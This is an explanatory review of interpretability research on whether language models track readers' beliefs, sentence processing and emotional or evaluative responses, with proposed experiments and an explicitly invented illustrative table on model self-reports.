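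## Do models track what a reader knows and how the reader works out a sentence?

Tom can hear the sarcasm in "You've outdone yourself this time" only if he knows about the smoke. If he left before the pan caught fire, the message may puzzle him. To predict how he will understand it, a model needs a record of what he knows, which may differ from what Maya knows and from what is true. It also needs some account of how people read, because they take in a sentence word by word and may settle on a meaning that later words show to be wrong. Researchers have mostly studied knowledge with stories about mistaken characters, and the reading process with sentences whose grammar is misleading.

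### A character with a false belief

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Psychologists often test it with a story in which someone misses an important event. In one story, from a collection called BigToM, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other, where she still believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

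Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, ran such stories through Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model. They followed each story with a statement about the milk and labelled it twice, once by whether Noor believed it and once by whether it was true.

| Does Noor see the swap? | The pitcher contains... | True according to Noor | True in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
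| Yes | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | oat milk | No | No |
| No | almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | oat milk | Yes | No |

They then trained linear probes on the output of each attention head at the last token. Many heads carried information about whether the statement was actually true. Most heads carried none about whether Noor would think it was true, but probes on a group of middle-layer heads predicted this with over 80% accuracy.

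The table shows why Noor's belief is harder to read than the facts. In these stories, whether the statement is true depends only on which milk it names, but whether Noor believes it depends on the combination of the milk and what she saw. If these heads encoded those two pieces of information only separately, a linear probe could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. Accuracy above 80% therefore suggests that the heads had already combined them.

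Next, Zhu and colleagues steered the heads towards "true for the character but false in fact" while the model answered questions about beliefs. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 33% to 66%, while steering in random directions left it at 33%. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 85% on stories in which the character saw the event. The share of scenarios in which it got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, so steering did more than make it favour the outdated answer. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, so most of that improvement could be a bias towards the outdated answer.

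The low starting scores reflect the size of these models. In the same comparison, GPT-4 answered 98% of the false-belief questions correctly.

### How a model connects people with what they know

A probe can show that a belief is readable from a model's activations without showing how the model computes it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps of that computation in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The task is to predict what Carla believes her container holds.

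The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID that marks it as first or second. At the word "coffee", it stores the drink's ID together with the IDs of Carla and her container. When asked about Carla and her container, the model uses their IDs to find the matching drink's ID, "second", and then uses that ID to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these two steps a lookback.

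To test this account, they took activations from another story, in which Carla comes first and pours tea, and patched them into the original story at the last token before the answer. Patching from about layer 56 onwards changed the answer to "tea", as expected if the activation contained the answer itself. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. An activation that held only the ID "first" would have this effect, because beer came first in the original story. The results were consistent across 80 test cases.

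Some stories also state whether Bob can observe Carla's actions. If he can, he should know about the coffee. If he can't, the model should answer "unknown". Patching in activations from a story where he can see her changed "unknown" to the right drink, but where the patch worked depended on the layer:

| What the researchers patched | Layers where it worked |
|---|---|
| The sentence about what Bob can see | 10 to 23 |
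| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch was enough alone. Prakash and colleagues interpret this as another lookback, in which the later tokens retrieve information about the person Bob observed. Because each story had only two characters, they couldn't determine exactly what the model retrieves.

The lookbacks that retrieve "coffee" would work equally well for a question about what Carla poured. They track who did what, and the task involves belief mainly through the sentence about what Bob can see. The characters in these stories also lack information rather than hold false beliefs, although the researchers report that the mechanism extends to BigToM. The researchers analysed only cases that the model answered correctly, so the mechanism explains only its correct answers.

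The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that slight changes in format can make models fail theory-of-mind tests. It also reports that models don't always act on their correct predictions of someone's mental state. Kwon found a similar gap in chat models, which encoded that a sender wanted recognition but offered feedback anyway.

### From a character to the reader

The same survey describes the factual viewpoint in Zhu and colleagues' experiment as that of an omniscient reader, while Zhu and colleagues treat it as the model's own belief. The experiment can't distinguish between the two because the narrator tells the reader everything relevant about the milk, so the facts, the reader's knowledge and whatever the model treats as true all coincide.

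Real readers don't know everything, and a text that describes what a character saw may not mention what its reader knows. Maya's message doesn't show whether Tom was in the kitchen, so a chatbot would have to infer it from earlier messages or from how he asks for help. Readers also learn from the text itself, unlike Noor, who learns nothing from the narrator of her story. If Maya adds that the smoke alarm went off for an hour, Tom now knows about the smoke even if he was out.

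When the prompt describes Tom, the model can treat him as another character, and something like the lookback mechanism might track what he knows. That wouldn't help with an unnamed reader, whose knowledge the model has to estimate from the kind of text.

A test should separate the reader's knowledge from the facts. Suppose Maya writes "Same as last Thursday, then" to Tom, who was there, and to a flatmate who moved in on Friday. The words and the facts are the same, but only Tom knows what she means. A probe that tracks the reader's knowledge should distinguish the two recipients, and its output for the new flatmate should change if an earlier message describes what happened on Thursday. The experiments with Noor, Bob and Carla don't test this, because their labels cover only the characters' beliefs and the facts.

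### Do models use the same units for minds and for implied meaning?

If a model works out what speakers mean by reasoning about their minds, damaging one ability should also damage the other. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues looked for this link in two ways in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026). First, they tested 48 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions, which test understanding of meaning in context, including implicature.

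Models that did well on theory-of-mind questions also tended to do well on pragmatics questions (r = 0.68). Larger models did better at both, which could produce a correlation by itself. But even after the researchers controlled for size and instruction tuning, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language ability did.

They then located the units involved using a method from brain imaging, which compares stories that require reasoning about minds with similar stories that don't. A unit is one entry in a layer's list of output numbers. In one example, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch records the offer as 1 euro and Ben rejects it. One question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he ends up with.

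The researchers used a t-test to compare each unit's values just before the answers to the two kinds of question. They selected the units with significant differences, up to 1% of the total, then set these units to zero in 20 models and repeated the tests. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units whose values differed least between the two kinds of question.

Removing the selected units reduced accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than the control removal did. The table gives the estimated drops, apparently in log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of regression.

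| Type of question | Total drop | Drop beyond the control |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Pragmatics | 0.30 | 0.07 |

By these estimates, removing the control units caused drops about three quarters as large. For a model that gets 60% of questions right, an extra drop of 0.07 would be less than two percentage points.

Tsvilodub and colleagues reasonably call their evidence suggestive. If the units serve social reasoning in particular, removing them should harm pragmatics more than general language ability. The estimated drop was larger for pragmatics, but the uncertainty was too great to establish a difference. The results also depended on which stories the researchers used to select the units. Removing units selected with false-belief stories or money games did more damage than the control. Removing units selected with stories about communicative intent did not, and the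 researchers call this puzzling because those stories are the closest to pragmatics.

Removing the units also made models worse at entity tracking, or following the things a text describes as they change. Both tasks may rely on something like ordering IDs, which connect people, objects and drinks without representing what anyone thinks. If so, the overlap could arise without a shared model of other minds.

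### A sentence that misleads its reader

Even a reader who knows all the relevant facts can misread a sentence partway through. In "After the politician signed the bill was published", most readers first take "the bill" to be what the politician signed, and they expect a comma and a new clause. The next word, "was", doesn't fit, so they have to go back and read "the bill" as the subject of "was published", which leaves unstated what the politician signed. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence, and people slow down at the word that reveals the mistake.

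Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied how two small models process such sentences. They stopped each sentence after "the bill" and compared the probability of a comma, which fits the misleading reading, with the probability of "was". Pythia-70m preferred the comma. When they replaced "signed" with "arrived", which can't take an object, that preference almost disappeared.

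They used sparse autoencoders to find the features behind this preference. Many early features detected particular words, such as "the", while later ones detected subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. On the ambiguous sentences, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average, so at least some sentences must have activated both kinds.

The researchers then turned the subject features up and the object features off at "bill", and adjusted the features for the ends of clauses. This made the model prefer "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. But these features are not the whole mechanism. On a measure of how well they alone reproduce the model's preference, where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 3.48 for this type of sentence and 0.20 for another.

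Hanna and Mueller also distinguish representing an ambiguity from recognising it. A model can keep both readings active without recognising that there are two, but it would need to recognise the ambiguity to understand a joke that depends on it.

People can keep a misreading even after they finish the sentence. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who was given the chicken smiled, people often still say that the boy fed the chicken. When researchers asked Gemma-2-2b questions about two types of these garden-path sentences, it answered 71% and 83% correctly. But its answers relied on almost none of the features that had shaped its predictions during the sentence, with an overlap of 0% for one type and 0.2% for the other. Many of the features that most influenced the answers just promoted "Yes" or "No". The model had represented competing grammatical readings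 while processing the sentence, as a person might, but it apparently didn't use them to answer the questions.

### Reading times and a model's inner layers

Reading times allow a more detailed comparison of models and people. People tend to spend longer on improbable words, which have high surprisal. Larger models predict text better, but surprisal from their final layer often fits human reading times worse than surprisal from smaller models.

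In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) fed the activation from an inner layer straight into the model's output step, skipping the later layers, and calculated each word's surprisal. They then measured how much this surprisal improved a prediction of reading time that already used word length, word frequency and the surprisal of the two preceding words. In GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, surprisal from inner layers usually fitted gaze durations and self-paced reading times better than surprisal from the final layer.

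The best layers depended on the reading task. In self-paced reading, people press a button to see each new word. In the Maze task, they choose which of two words can continue the sentence. The table shows how much the fit improved under each method for the same set of stories. Higher numbers mean a better fit.

| Layers | Self-paced reading | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Second fifth | 23.8 | 4.3 |
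| Third fifth | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 13.4 | 18.2 |
| Last fifth | 7.1 | 31.8 |

Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that this reflects how much context people use. Predictions from early layers depend more on the immediately preceding words, and someone reading quickly may also use little context, while the Maze task requires more. But the pattern didn't clearly extend to measures such as the time people spend on a word when they return to it, and in one set of unrelated sentences, later layers best fit even gaze durations.

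Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, point out that the 2025 study chose the best layers and measured their fit on the same data, which favours inner layers. The averages in the table are less vulnerable to this, because each covers a fifth of the layers. Their own study asks where in the model the prediction for each word settles. They measure this with the resolution depth

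D = Σ vᵢ|sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

where sᵢ is the word's surprisal after layer i, and vᵢ is the midpoint of that step on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has four layers, and one word's surprisal goes from 10 to 4, 2, 2 and 2. Its depth is (6 × 0.125 + 2 × 0.375)/8 = 0.19. If another word goes from 10 to 10, 10, 8 and 2, its depth is 0.81, although both words end with the same surprisal.

Across ten models and eight English reading datasets, people read words with greater depth more slowly than equally surprising words with less depth. The effect was small and uneven. Depth improved predictions of reading time by about a third as much as the model's uncertainty before each word did, and when the researchers treated the datasets as a sample of possible datasets, the average gain was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.37). In seven of the eight datasets, depth predicted reading time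 better than a version calculated with the layers in random order, so layer order seems to matter.

A probe can also predict reading times directly from activations. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) found that early-layer activations predicted English readers' first fixations and gaze durations better than surprisal did. Surprisal was better for total reading time, and in Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish it often matched or outperformed the activations.

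The label in this experiment is a reader's behaviour, but the activations that predict it may not represent a reader. Tsipidi and colleagues attribute the early layers' success to information about words and basic structure. Riccio and Maturo cite evidence that predictors made of many numbers, like these, keep much of their fit when the numbers come from an untrained network, which can't have learned anything about readers.

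Garden-path sentences are a harder test. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports that surprisal from current models severely underestimates how much these sentences slow readers down. But models can be trained to match readers much more closely. After further training to fit human reading times on garden-path sentences, the models also predicted the slowdown on sentences they hadn't seen.

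### Resembling a reader and representing one

A child who stumbles over "was" in the politician sentence is processing it as readers do, but isn't thinking about readers. An editor who knows what the sentence means may read it easily and still add a comma because other people will stumble. Reading-time studies test whether models process sentences as readers do, like the child. To predict how Tom will take a message, a chatbot has to anticipate someone else's reading, as the editor does.

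Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, make a related distinction between matching people's answers and matching the computations that produce them. Their example is the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a mark on its own forehead. A robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it sees a red dot would pass without recognising anything. But even a model that matched the computations people use to read would not thereby represent a reader. It would do so if it also carried information about how someone else was reading, and that information could differ from its own interpretation.

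Putting two readers in one text would separate these possibilities. Suppose Lena hears the politician sentence read aloud with a pause after "signed", while Omar reads it silently without a comma. The sentence appears only once, so the model has a single surprisal value at "was", which can't distinguish Lena from Omar. If the activations at later mentions of their names showed that Omar had been misled and Lena hadn't, the model would be encoding something about each reader. If changing the activation for Omar also changed the model's answer about him but not about Lena, the model would be using that information.

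The model's own processing could still contribute to such a representation. Hu and colleagues mention the theory that people understand others by simulating them with their own decision-making. A model might similarly use its own surprisal at a word to predict where a reader will stumble, but it would have to retrieve a trace of that surprisal when asked. Gemma-2-2b didn't reuse its garden-path features to answer questions about a sentence's meaning. This is weak evidence against the idea, because it comes from one small model and the questions weren't about readers. A model that did rely on its own surprisal would also tend to approve sentences that trip people up, because its surprisal rises too little at words like "was".

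## Do models encode what a reader will feel or judge?

Researchers can't show that a model encodes a reader's response unless they know how readers responded, and few datasets record that. The studies that come closest take their labels from examiners who graded essays, people deciding whether to give to charity, and often another language model used in place of readers, so a successful probe is evidence only about what those labels record.

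### Predicting a sentence's emotional ending

In *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, Gagne and Dayan (2023) used two classifiers trained on human judgements to label about two million sentences, mostly from Reddit, for valence, determination, admiration, annoyance and anxiety. Each label is a score that estimates how likely a rater would be to find that emotion in the finished sentence. Like most sentiment labels, these scores reflect what readers attribute to a text, not what they feel.

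The researchers tried to predict a sentence's final score from GPT-2's activations partway through it. A sentence that begins "I think this is" could end as praise or criticism, so they predicted ten quantiles of the possible scores instead of a single value. The 25% quantile, for example, is the value that a quarter of the scores fall below.

Suppose eight sentences share an opening, and their final valence scores are −0.9, −0.7, −0.4, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. To learn the 25% quantile, training uses a penalty of 0.75 times the error when the guess is too high and 0.25 times the error when it is too low. A guess of −0.5 has two scores below it and six above. Raising it by a small amount d adds 2 × 0.75d to the penalty and subtracts 6 × 0.25d. These are equal, so the guess stays at −0.5, with a quarter of the scores below it. The average of the eight scores is 0.04, which is close to neutral,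 although five of the sentences end at least 0.5 away from neutral.

A small network made these predictions from GPT-2's final-layer activation at each token. On a million new sentences, the share of valence scores below each predicted quantile was within one percentage point of the correct share. For the four emotions, the largest errors were between two and seven points. A forecaster who ignored the text and always gave the overall distribution of scores would also pass this test. It is better evidence that, for the 1,000 most common openings, the predicted quantiles closely matched the scores of the sentences that began with them.

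The predictions also changed sensibly at the word "but", often from positive to negative or the reverse. After "Some days are really hard, but", the network predicted more determination, and after "Sometimes he isn't very good, but", more admiration. GPT-2's activations at "but" therefore contain information about how the sentence is likely to continue. Gagne and Dayan also used the predictions to choose GPT-2's next words, which made its sentences more emotional. That doesn't show that GPT-2 itself uses the information, because the separate network chose the words.

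The spread of the predictions reflects uncertainty about how a sentence will end, not disagreement among readers. The scoring method can hide disagreement because it subtracts the probability that a sentence is negative from the probability that it is positive. A sentence that divides raters equally could therefore score 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as a neutral sentence. The researchers suggest that the predictions change in the same way as a person's expectations while reading, but testing this would require people to rate unfinished sentences.

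### A listener's change of mind

Persuasion can be labeled more directly, by whether a person does what they were asked to do. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, tested probes on conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity, labeled by whether the second person decided to donate. They also used model-written conversations labeled by GPT-4.

GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 in which persuasion succeeded and 100 in which it failed. The researchers recorded activations from a late layer of Llama-3.2-3B and applied the probe after each turn. On the model-written conversations, the probe separated successful from unsuccessful persuasion perfectly by the second-to-last turn. On the human conversations, it performed best around the middle of the conversation.

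The probe could be tracking the listener's change of mind or just their replies. In one failed attempt at persuasion, its estimate of success dropped sharply when the listener wrote "I just can't see doing that", then rose near the end at "Have a nice day!" Jaipersaud and colleagues acknowledge that the probe scored a friendly goodbye as persuasion.

The results across all the human conversations also suggest that the probe depends on the wording of recent turns. People who have agreed to donate don't usually change their minds while saying goodbye, and by then the model has processed the entire conversation. A probe that tracked the listener's decision should therefore be most accurate at the end, but accuracy was lower there than in the middle. Another weakness of the test conversations is that GPT-4.1 wrote some of the unsuccessful ones, which may contain clearer refusals than people usually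 give. The researchers added these because most of the original conversations were successful.

The study's other probes are even weaker evidence of a message's effect. One identified whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility, which is a property of the message. GPT-4 and a human annotator often disagreed about this (Cohen's κ = 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the researchers compared the probe with GPT-4's answers. Five more estimated the listener's personality. The agreeableness estimate fell sharply when one listener asked a clarifying question, so it probably reflected the listener's manner in that turn.

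A stricter test would cut off each conversation after the persuader's main appeal, before the listener replies. It would also need to compare listeners whose earlier replies were similar, since someone who has been friendly so far is more likely to donate. If the probe could still predict who would donate, the activations would contain information about the appeal's likely effect on each listener.

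Reports of how people felt after reading can have the same limitation. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) used essays by people who had just read news articles, along with scores for each person's empathy and distress. A linear model predicted these scores from GPT-2's activations, averaged over all the tokens in an essay, with correlations of 0.69 for empathy and 0.54 for distress. The activations came from the reader's essay, not the article that had affected the reader, so the model had access to what the person wrote afterwards, as in the charity conversations.

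### What examiners think of an essay

Examiners are readers too, but they follow a marking scheme instead of reporting a personal reaction. Several studies have looked for examiners' scores in the activations of models given the same text.

Zuo, You and colleagues (2026), in *From Texts to Scores*, probed eight language models using two collections of English essays (ASAP++ and CSEE) and one of Portuguese essays (ENEM). Linear probes recovered information about essay quality, and nonlinear probes were at best slightly better. This information built up gradually across the layers. The probes transferred partially to essays on new questions, even when the marking schemes differed. Some individual neurons correlated strongly with the scores, and for longer essays, more of these neurons were in deeper layers.

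Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) test transfer in more detail in *Activations as Features*. They used ASAP and ASAP++, in which human graders scored essays answering eight questions, overall and for traits such as organisation and word choice. The researchers trained probes on the essays for seven questions and tested them on the eighth. They measured agreement with the graders using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's κ that penalises large errors more than small ones.

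Chi and colleagues tested six models: four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, Llama-2-7b-chat and a DeepSeek model based on Llama. The best attention heads in Qwen3-8B reached an average kappa of 0.654, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier scoring system. However, the researchers picked the best heads using the test essays, and Llama-2 has 1,024 heads to choose from, so they don't claim to have beaten the earlier system. For some traits and questions, heads in layers 10 to 16 of Llama-2's 32 layers predicted scores better than heads in earlier or later layers.

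The prompt also mattered. Before recording activations, the researchers gave each model the essay question and told it to evaluate the essay. When they gave Llama-2 only the essay, the average kappa fell from 0.652 to 0.527. So the activations contain information about quality even when nobody asks for a judgement, but asking for one makes more of that information available at the last token. The same could be true of a reader's feelings, so a probe that succeeds after a question like "How will Tom take this?" might do worse when the model is just reading Maya's message.

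### One general sense of quality

In *Activations as Features*, directions for different essay traits were often similar, even though an examiner may dislike an essay's grammar and have no complaint about its argument. The directions' average cosine similarity was above 0.8 for most essay questions. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) tested whether such directions have separate effects on a model's scores.

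One study used 75 answers to an English test for college students in Taiwan. Examiners had given each answer an overall score. In 25 base models with up to 10 billion parameters, a linear probe on the best layer explained an average of 77% of the variation in scores for essays, 63% for emails and 43% for short answers. The researchers repeated the procedure with shuffled scores to rule out chance, but the probe may still have relied on simple cues such as length, since better writers may also write more.

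To find a direction for each marking criterion, the researchers had a language model rewrite 26 good answers so that each version was worse in only one respect, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained graders correctly identified the intended fault in all 104 rewritten answers. The researchers computed each direction as the difference of means between the originals and the damaged versions, then steered the models along it while they scored the damaged answers.

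If the criteria worked separately, the grammar direction would help an answer with bad grammar more than the vocabulary direction would. Five of the six directions raised the scores of the answers they matched, by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points on scales that went up to 5 or 6. But the matching direction raised scores by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, less than 2% of the effect.

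Two directions can differ without having separate effects. Suppose the grammar direction is (3, 1, 0) and the vocabulary direction is (3, 0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 9/10. If the model's score depends only on the first number, adding either direction raises the score equally, whatever is wrong with the answer. Huang and colleagues found something similar. After they removed the part shared by all the criteria's directions, what was left of each direction affected scores about as much as a random direction did. When they removed only the overlap between two directions at a time, both still raised scores, by 0.19 and 0.18 points more than a random direction, and matching again made no clear difference.

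Human examiners may work in a similar way. In what psychologists call the halo effect, a good overall impression tends to raise the scores for individual qualities. The models could have learned this pattern from people, or they could be merging criteria that examiners keep apart. The answers had only overall scores, so we can't tell from the study which is true.

The base models' own scores also agreed fairly poorly with the human scores, with a median correlation of 0.41. However, even the seven best models showed almost no advantage for the matching direction. The direction that the probe used to predict human scores raised the models' scores less than the criterion directions did, and the spelling and punctuation direction had the strongest effect. This suggests that the models contain information about what examiners value but rely more on surface errors when they assign a score.

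A probe for "the reader will be offended" and another for "the reader will be bored" might both work mainly by detecting unpleasant or badly written text. To show that a model encodes offence in particular, researchers would have to steer it along the "offended" direction and check that this changes its answers about offence more than its answers about boredom.

### Responses that change through a story

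In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) tracked how suspense in stories and humour in stand-up comedy change from one passage to the next. GPT-5.4-mini supplied almost all the ratings by reading each text one segment at a time and estimating, from 0 to 100, how much suspense or amusement a reader would feel.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B to predict the rating of the next segment and used its predictions to guide a second model as it wrote that segment. Unguided models tended to put a punchline in almost every segment, whereas human comedians alternated between setting up a joke and delivering it. The guidance brought the ratings closer to those of human-written texts, reducing the error by 12% to 35%.

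The researchers did the "steering" by putting the predicted rating in the writing model's prompt, then choosing the one of six drafts whose rating was closest to it. They didn't examine or change activations. So the study shows that a trained model can forecast these ratings from text, but not how the model represents them. They had to train Qwen because untrained models predicted poorly. Those poor predictions are weak evidence about whether untrained models encode a reader's current response, because the task was to predict the response to a passage nobody had written yet.

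Ten English speakers also rated some of the texts, and their average ratings broadly agreed with GPT-5.4-mini's. But when the model's ratings for two passages differed by less than 10 points, the human ratings didn't reliably show which passage had the stronger effect. The same model provided the training ratings, chose among the drafts and measured the improvement, so part of the improvement may reflect biases in its ratings. The researchers wanted people to compare the finished stories, but people disagreed so much that reliable results would have required too many ratings.

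### When readers disagree

Suppose ten people rate a blunt piece of feedback on a scale from −3 to 3. Five find it refreshing and give it 2, and five find it insulting and give it −2. The average is 0, a rating none of them gave. If all ten rate a bus timetable 0, a probe trained on average ratings will learn to treat the two texts alike. The standard deviation would distinguish them because it is 2 for the feedback and 0 for the timetable.

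Readers disagree even when researchers tell them which emotion to imagine. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), 72 people in the United States imagined being in everyday situations and feeling a named emotion, such as anger. They rated the situations on 17 scales, including how pleasant each one was and how much effort it needed. Each averaged rating combined the ratings of 3.7 people on average, and the reliability of these averages was only 0.44. The standard formula for converting this to the reliability of one person's rating gives 0.44/(3.7 − 2.7 × 0.44) = 0.18, so less than a fifth of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the situations.

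Much of the rest came from people's consistent ways of responding. When the researchers split the situations each person had rated into two halves, individual differences in one half correlated at 0.66 with those in the other. A model could therefore in principle predict some of the disagreement if it knew enough about the reader.

Eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated the same 270 situations. They arranged emotions in roughly the same way as people, but their ratings were more alike for situations involving the same emotion and further apart for different emotions. Models from different companies also agreed with one another more than groups of people did. Some of the extra spread in the human ratings may depend on which few people rated each situation, but people also differed from one another in consistent ways, which suggests that chance isn't the whole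 explanation.

Asking the models to answer as people from various demographic groups changed their ratings but did not make the overall pattern more like that of human readers. In Olmo 3, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training, the pattern was already present before the model was trained to act as an assistant. The study compares the models' answers, not their activations, so a model might encode more variety than it expresses. Even so, labels supplied by models instead of readers will probably make readers look more alike than they are.

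None of these studies trained a probe to predict how much readers will disagree, but the quantile method could be adapted to do so. The training data would have eight readers' ratings of each finished sentence instead of eight endings for each opening. In Gagne and Dayan's study, the predicted range narrows by the end of the sentence because each sentence has a single final score. With ratings from many readers, the range should stay wide at the end if readers disagree about the sentence.

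To predict how a particular reader will respond, a model needs information about that person, such as a description in the prompt or things they have written before. Soni and colleagues tested HaRT, a model that updates a vector for each person as it reads their texts in order. HaRT's averaged activations predicted empathy with a correlation of 0.75 and distress with 0.68, compared with 0.69 and 0.54 for GPT-2. HaRT's extra training may explain some of this improvement, and it still had access to the essay each person wrote after reading the article. A test of reader response would give HaRT a person's earlier essays and a new article, then check whether its activations predict that person's distress before they write about the article.

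### Separating the writer's feeling from the reader's

In ordinary messages, the writer and the reader usually feel the same way, so an experiment should focus on messages where their feelings differ. Sending the same words to different people is one way to create such messages.

For example, Rosa and Ines have auditioned for the only leading part in a play. Rosa sends one of two messages to either her father or Ines.

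| Rosa's message | Rosa feels | Her father feels | Ines feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They've given me the lead" | Happy | Happy | Disappointed |
| "They've turned me down for the lead" | Sad | Sad | Hopeful |

Across the four combinations of message and recipient, neither Rosa's feeling, the wording, nor the recipient's identity predicts the reader's feeling on its own. As with Noor's beliefs about the milk, a linear probe with accuracy well above 75% would suggest that the model had combined the message and the recipient.

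The prompt would have to introduce the recipient before the message, because activations can't reflect later text. It should also first tell the model to do something unemotional, such as counting the message's words, so that the activations are less likely to reflect a sympathetic or congratulatory reply. The researchers would train the probe on some kinds of rivalry, such as auditions and job applications, and test it on others, such as elections. Otherwise, the probe might learn only facts about auditions.

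Even a successful probe might detect whether the news is good for the reader rather than how the reader feels. The painkiller message raised a similar problem, because danger and alarm usually occur together. Another version could separate the reader's feeling from the effect of the news by telling the model that Ines mistakenly believes the play has two leading parts. Rosa's success is still bad news for Ines, but Ines is pleased to read about it. A probe that detects the reader's feeling should then give a positive result.

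The next step would be to change the activations along the reader's direction and ask how Rosa and Ines each feel. Only the answer about Ines should change. To test whether the model uses the direction when it isn't asked about feelings, the researchers could remove it and ask the model to write Ines's next message. If the model relies on the direction, it should become worse at matching her reply to her situation. The vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found for a listener's emotion would be natural directions to try first.

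The labels should come from people. Rosa and Ines are invented, so the researchers would also need real messages whose senders and recipients had each reported how they felt. They should keep each recipient's answer separate, because two rivals may take the same news differently.

In this design, the prompt describes the reader, so the model can treat Ines as another character. Stand-up comedy could provide a test with readers who don't appear in the text. A comedian may sound exasperated about how schools teach arithmetic while the audience laughs. Researchers could pair each routine with a version that makes the same complaint in similar words but spoils the joke, for example by giving away the punchline at the start. One group would check that both versions sound equally exasperated, and another would rate how funny they were. A probe that tracked the audience's amusement would score the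 original higher, while one that tracked only the comedian's irritation would score the two versions about the same.

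## When a model describes a sentence's effect, is it reporting an internal judgement?

Researchers can probe a model's activations, but most chatbot users can only ask the model questions. Suppose a manager drafts an email to an employee, Priya, that says "Thanks for finally sending the report", and asks a chatbot how it will come across. The chatbot answers that "finally" sounds like a reproach and that Priya may feel hurt. That is probably right, but it doesn't show how the chatbot arrived at its answer.

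### Three sources of the same answer

The chatbot may have worked out the effect only when the manager asked. Until then, its activations might have encoded little more than the email's literal meaning. In that case, its answer was a new analysis prompted by the question: "finally" implies a delay, and people dislike reminders of their delays.

The model may instead have repeated common opinion. People have written plenty of advice about passive-aggressive emails, and a model trained on that advice could learn to flag "finally" without representing how Priya would read the word.

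The answer may instead depend on a stored judgement. In that case, the activations already contained information about Priya's likely reaction by the end of the email, and the model used that information to answer the question.

An answer can combine all of these, and the manager has little reason to care which one produced it, but a researcher does. If a model's answers depend on stored judgements, asking it could replace some of the work of training probes. If they don't, the chatbot's explanation is just an opinion about the email. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that the same problem arises with people, who often make up explanations of their own behaviour.

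Because activations can't reflect later text, anything that the email's activations contain about Priya's reaction was there before the manager asked.

### Why accuracy isn't enough

All three sources lead to the same answer on ordinary sentences, so no number of correct answers there would distinguish them. A useful test needs a case where they lead to different answers.

| Test | Fresh analysis | Common opinion | Stored judgement |
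|---|---|---|---|
| Add context that reverses the effect, such as a running joke about "finally" | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
| Compare the answers with the model's own probe scores and with a similar model's | May fit its own better | Fits both about equally | Fits its own better |
| Alter the judgement in the email's activations before the question | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |

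The last test is the most direct, but a fresh analysis also has to get its information about the email from those activations. If the altered direction carries the harshness of the wording as well as Priya's reaction, the change will affect a fresh analysis too. Researchers would therefore need control questions, such as how annoyed the manager is or how formal the email sounds, and only the answer about Priya should change.

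### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is a rating from 0 to 10 of how hurt the recipient of a sentence would feel. The probe scores come from activations recorded before any question was asked, rescaled to match the human ratings. Models A and B then rate the sentences in words. For simplicity, both models have the same probe scores.

| Sentence | People | Probe | Model A's answer | Model B's answer |
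|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for finally sending the report." | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| "Your talk was fine." | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| "You look tired today." | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| "I've given the project to someone else." | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| "See you at noon." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Nobody wants you here." | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The two models are equally accurate, because each differs from people's ratings by one point on four sentences and matches them on the other two. Model B's answers correlate with the probe scores at 0.77 across all six sentences, but this is weak evidence that the two depend on the same judgement, because the correlation comes almost entirely from the last two sentences, where everyone agrees. On the other four, the correlation is 0.09 for Model B and 0.87 for Model A.

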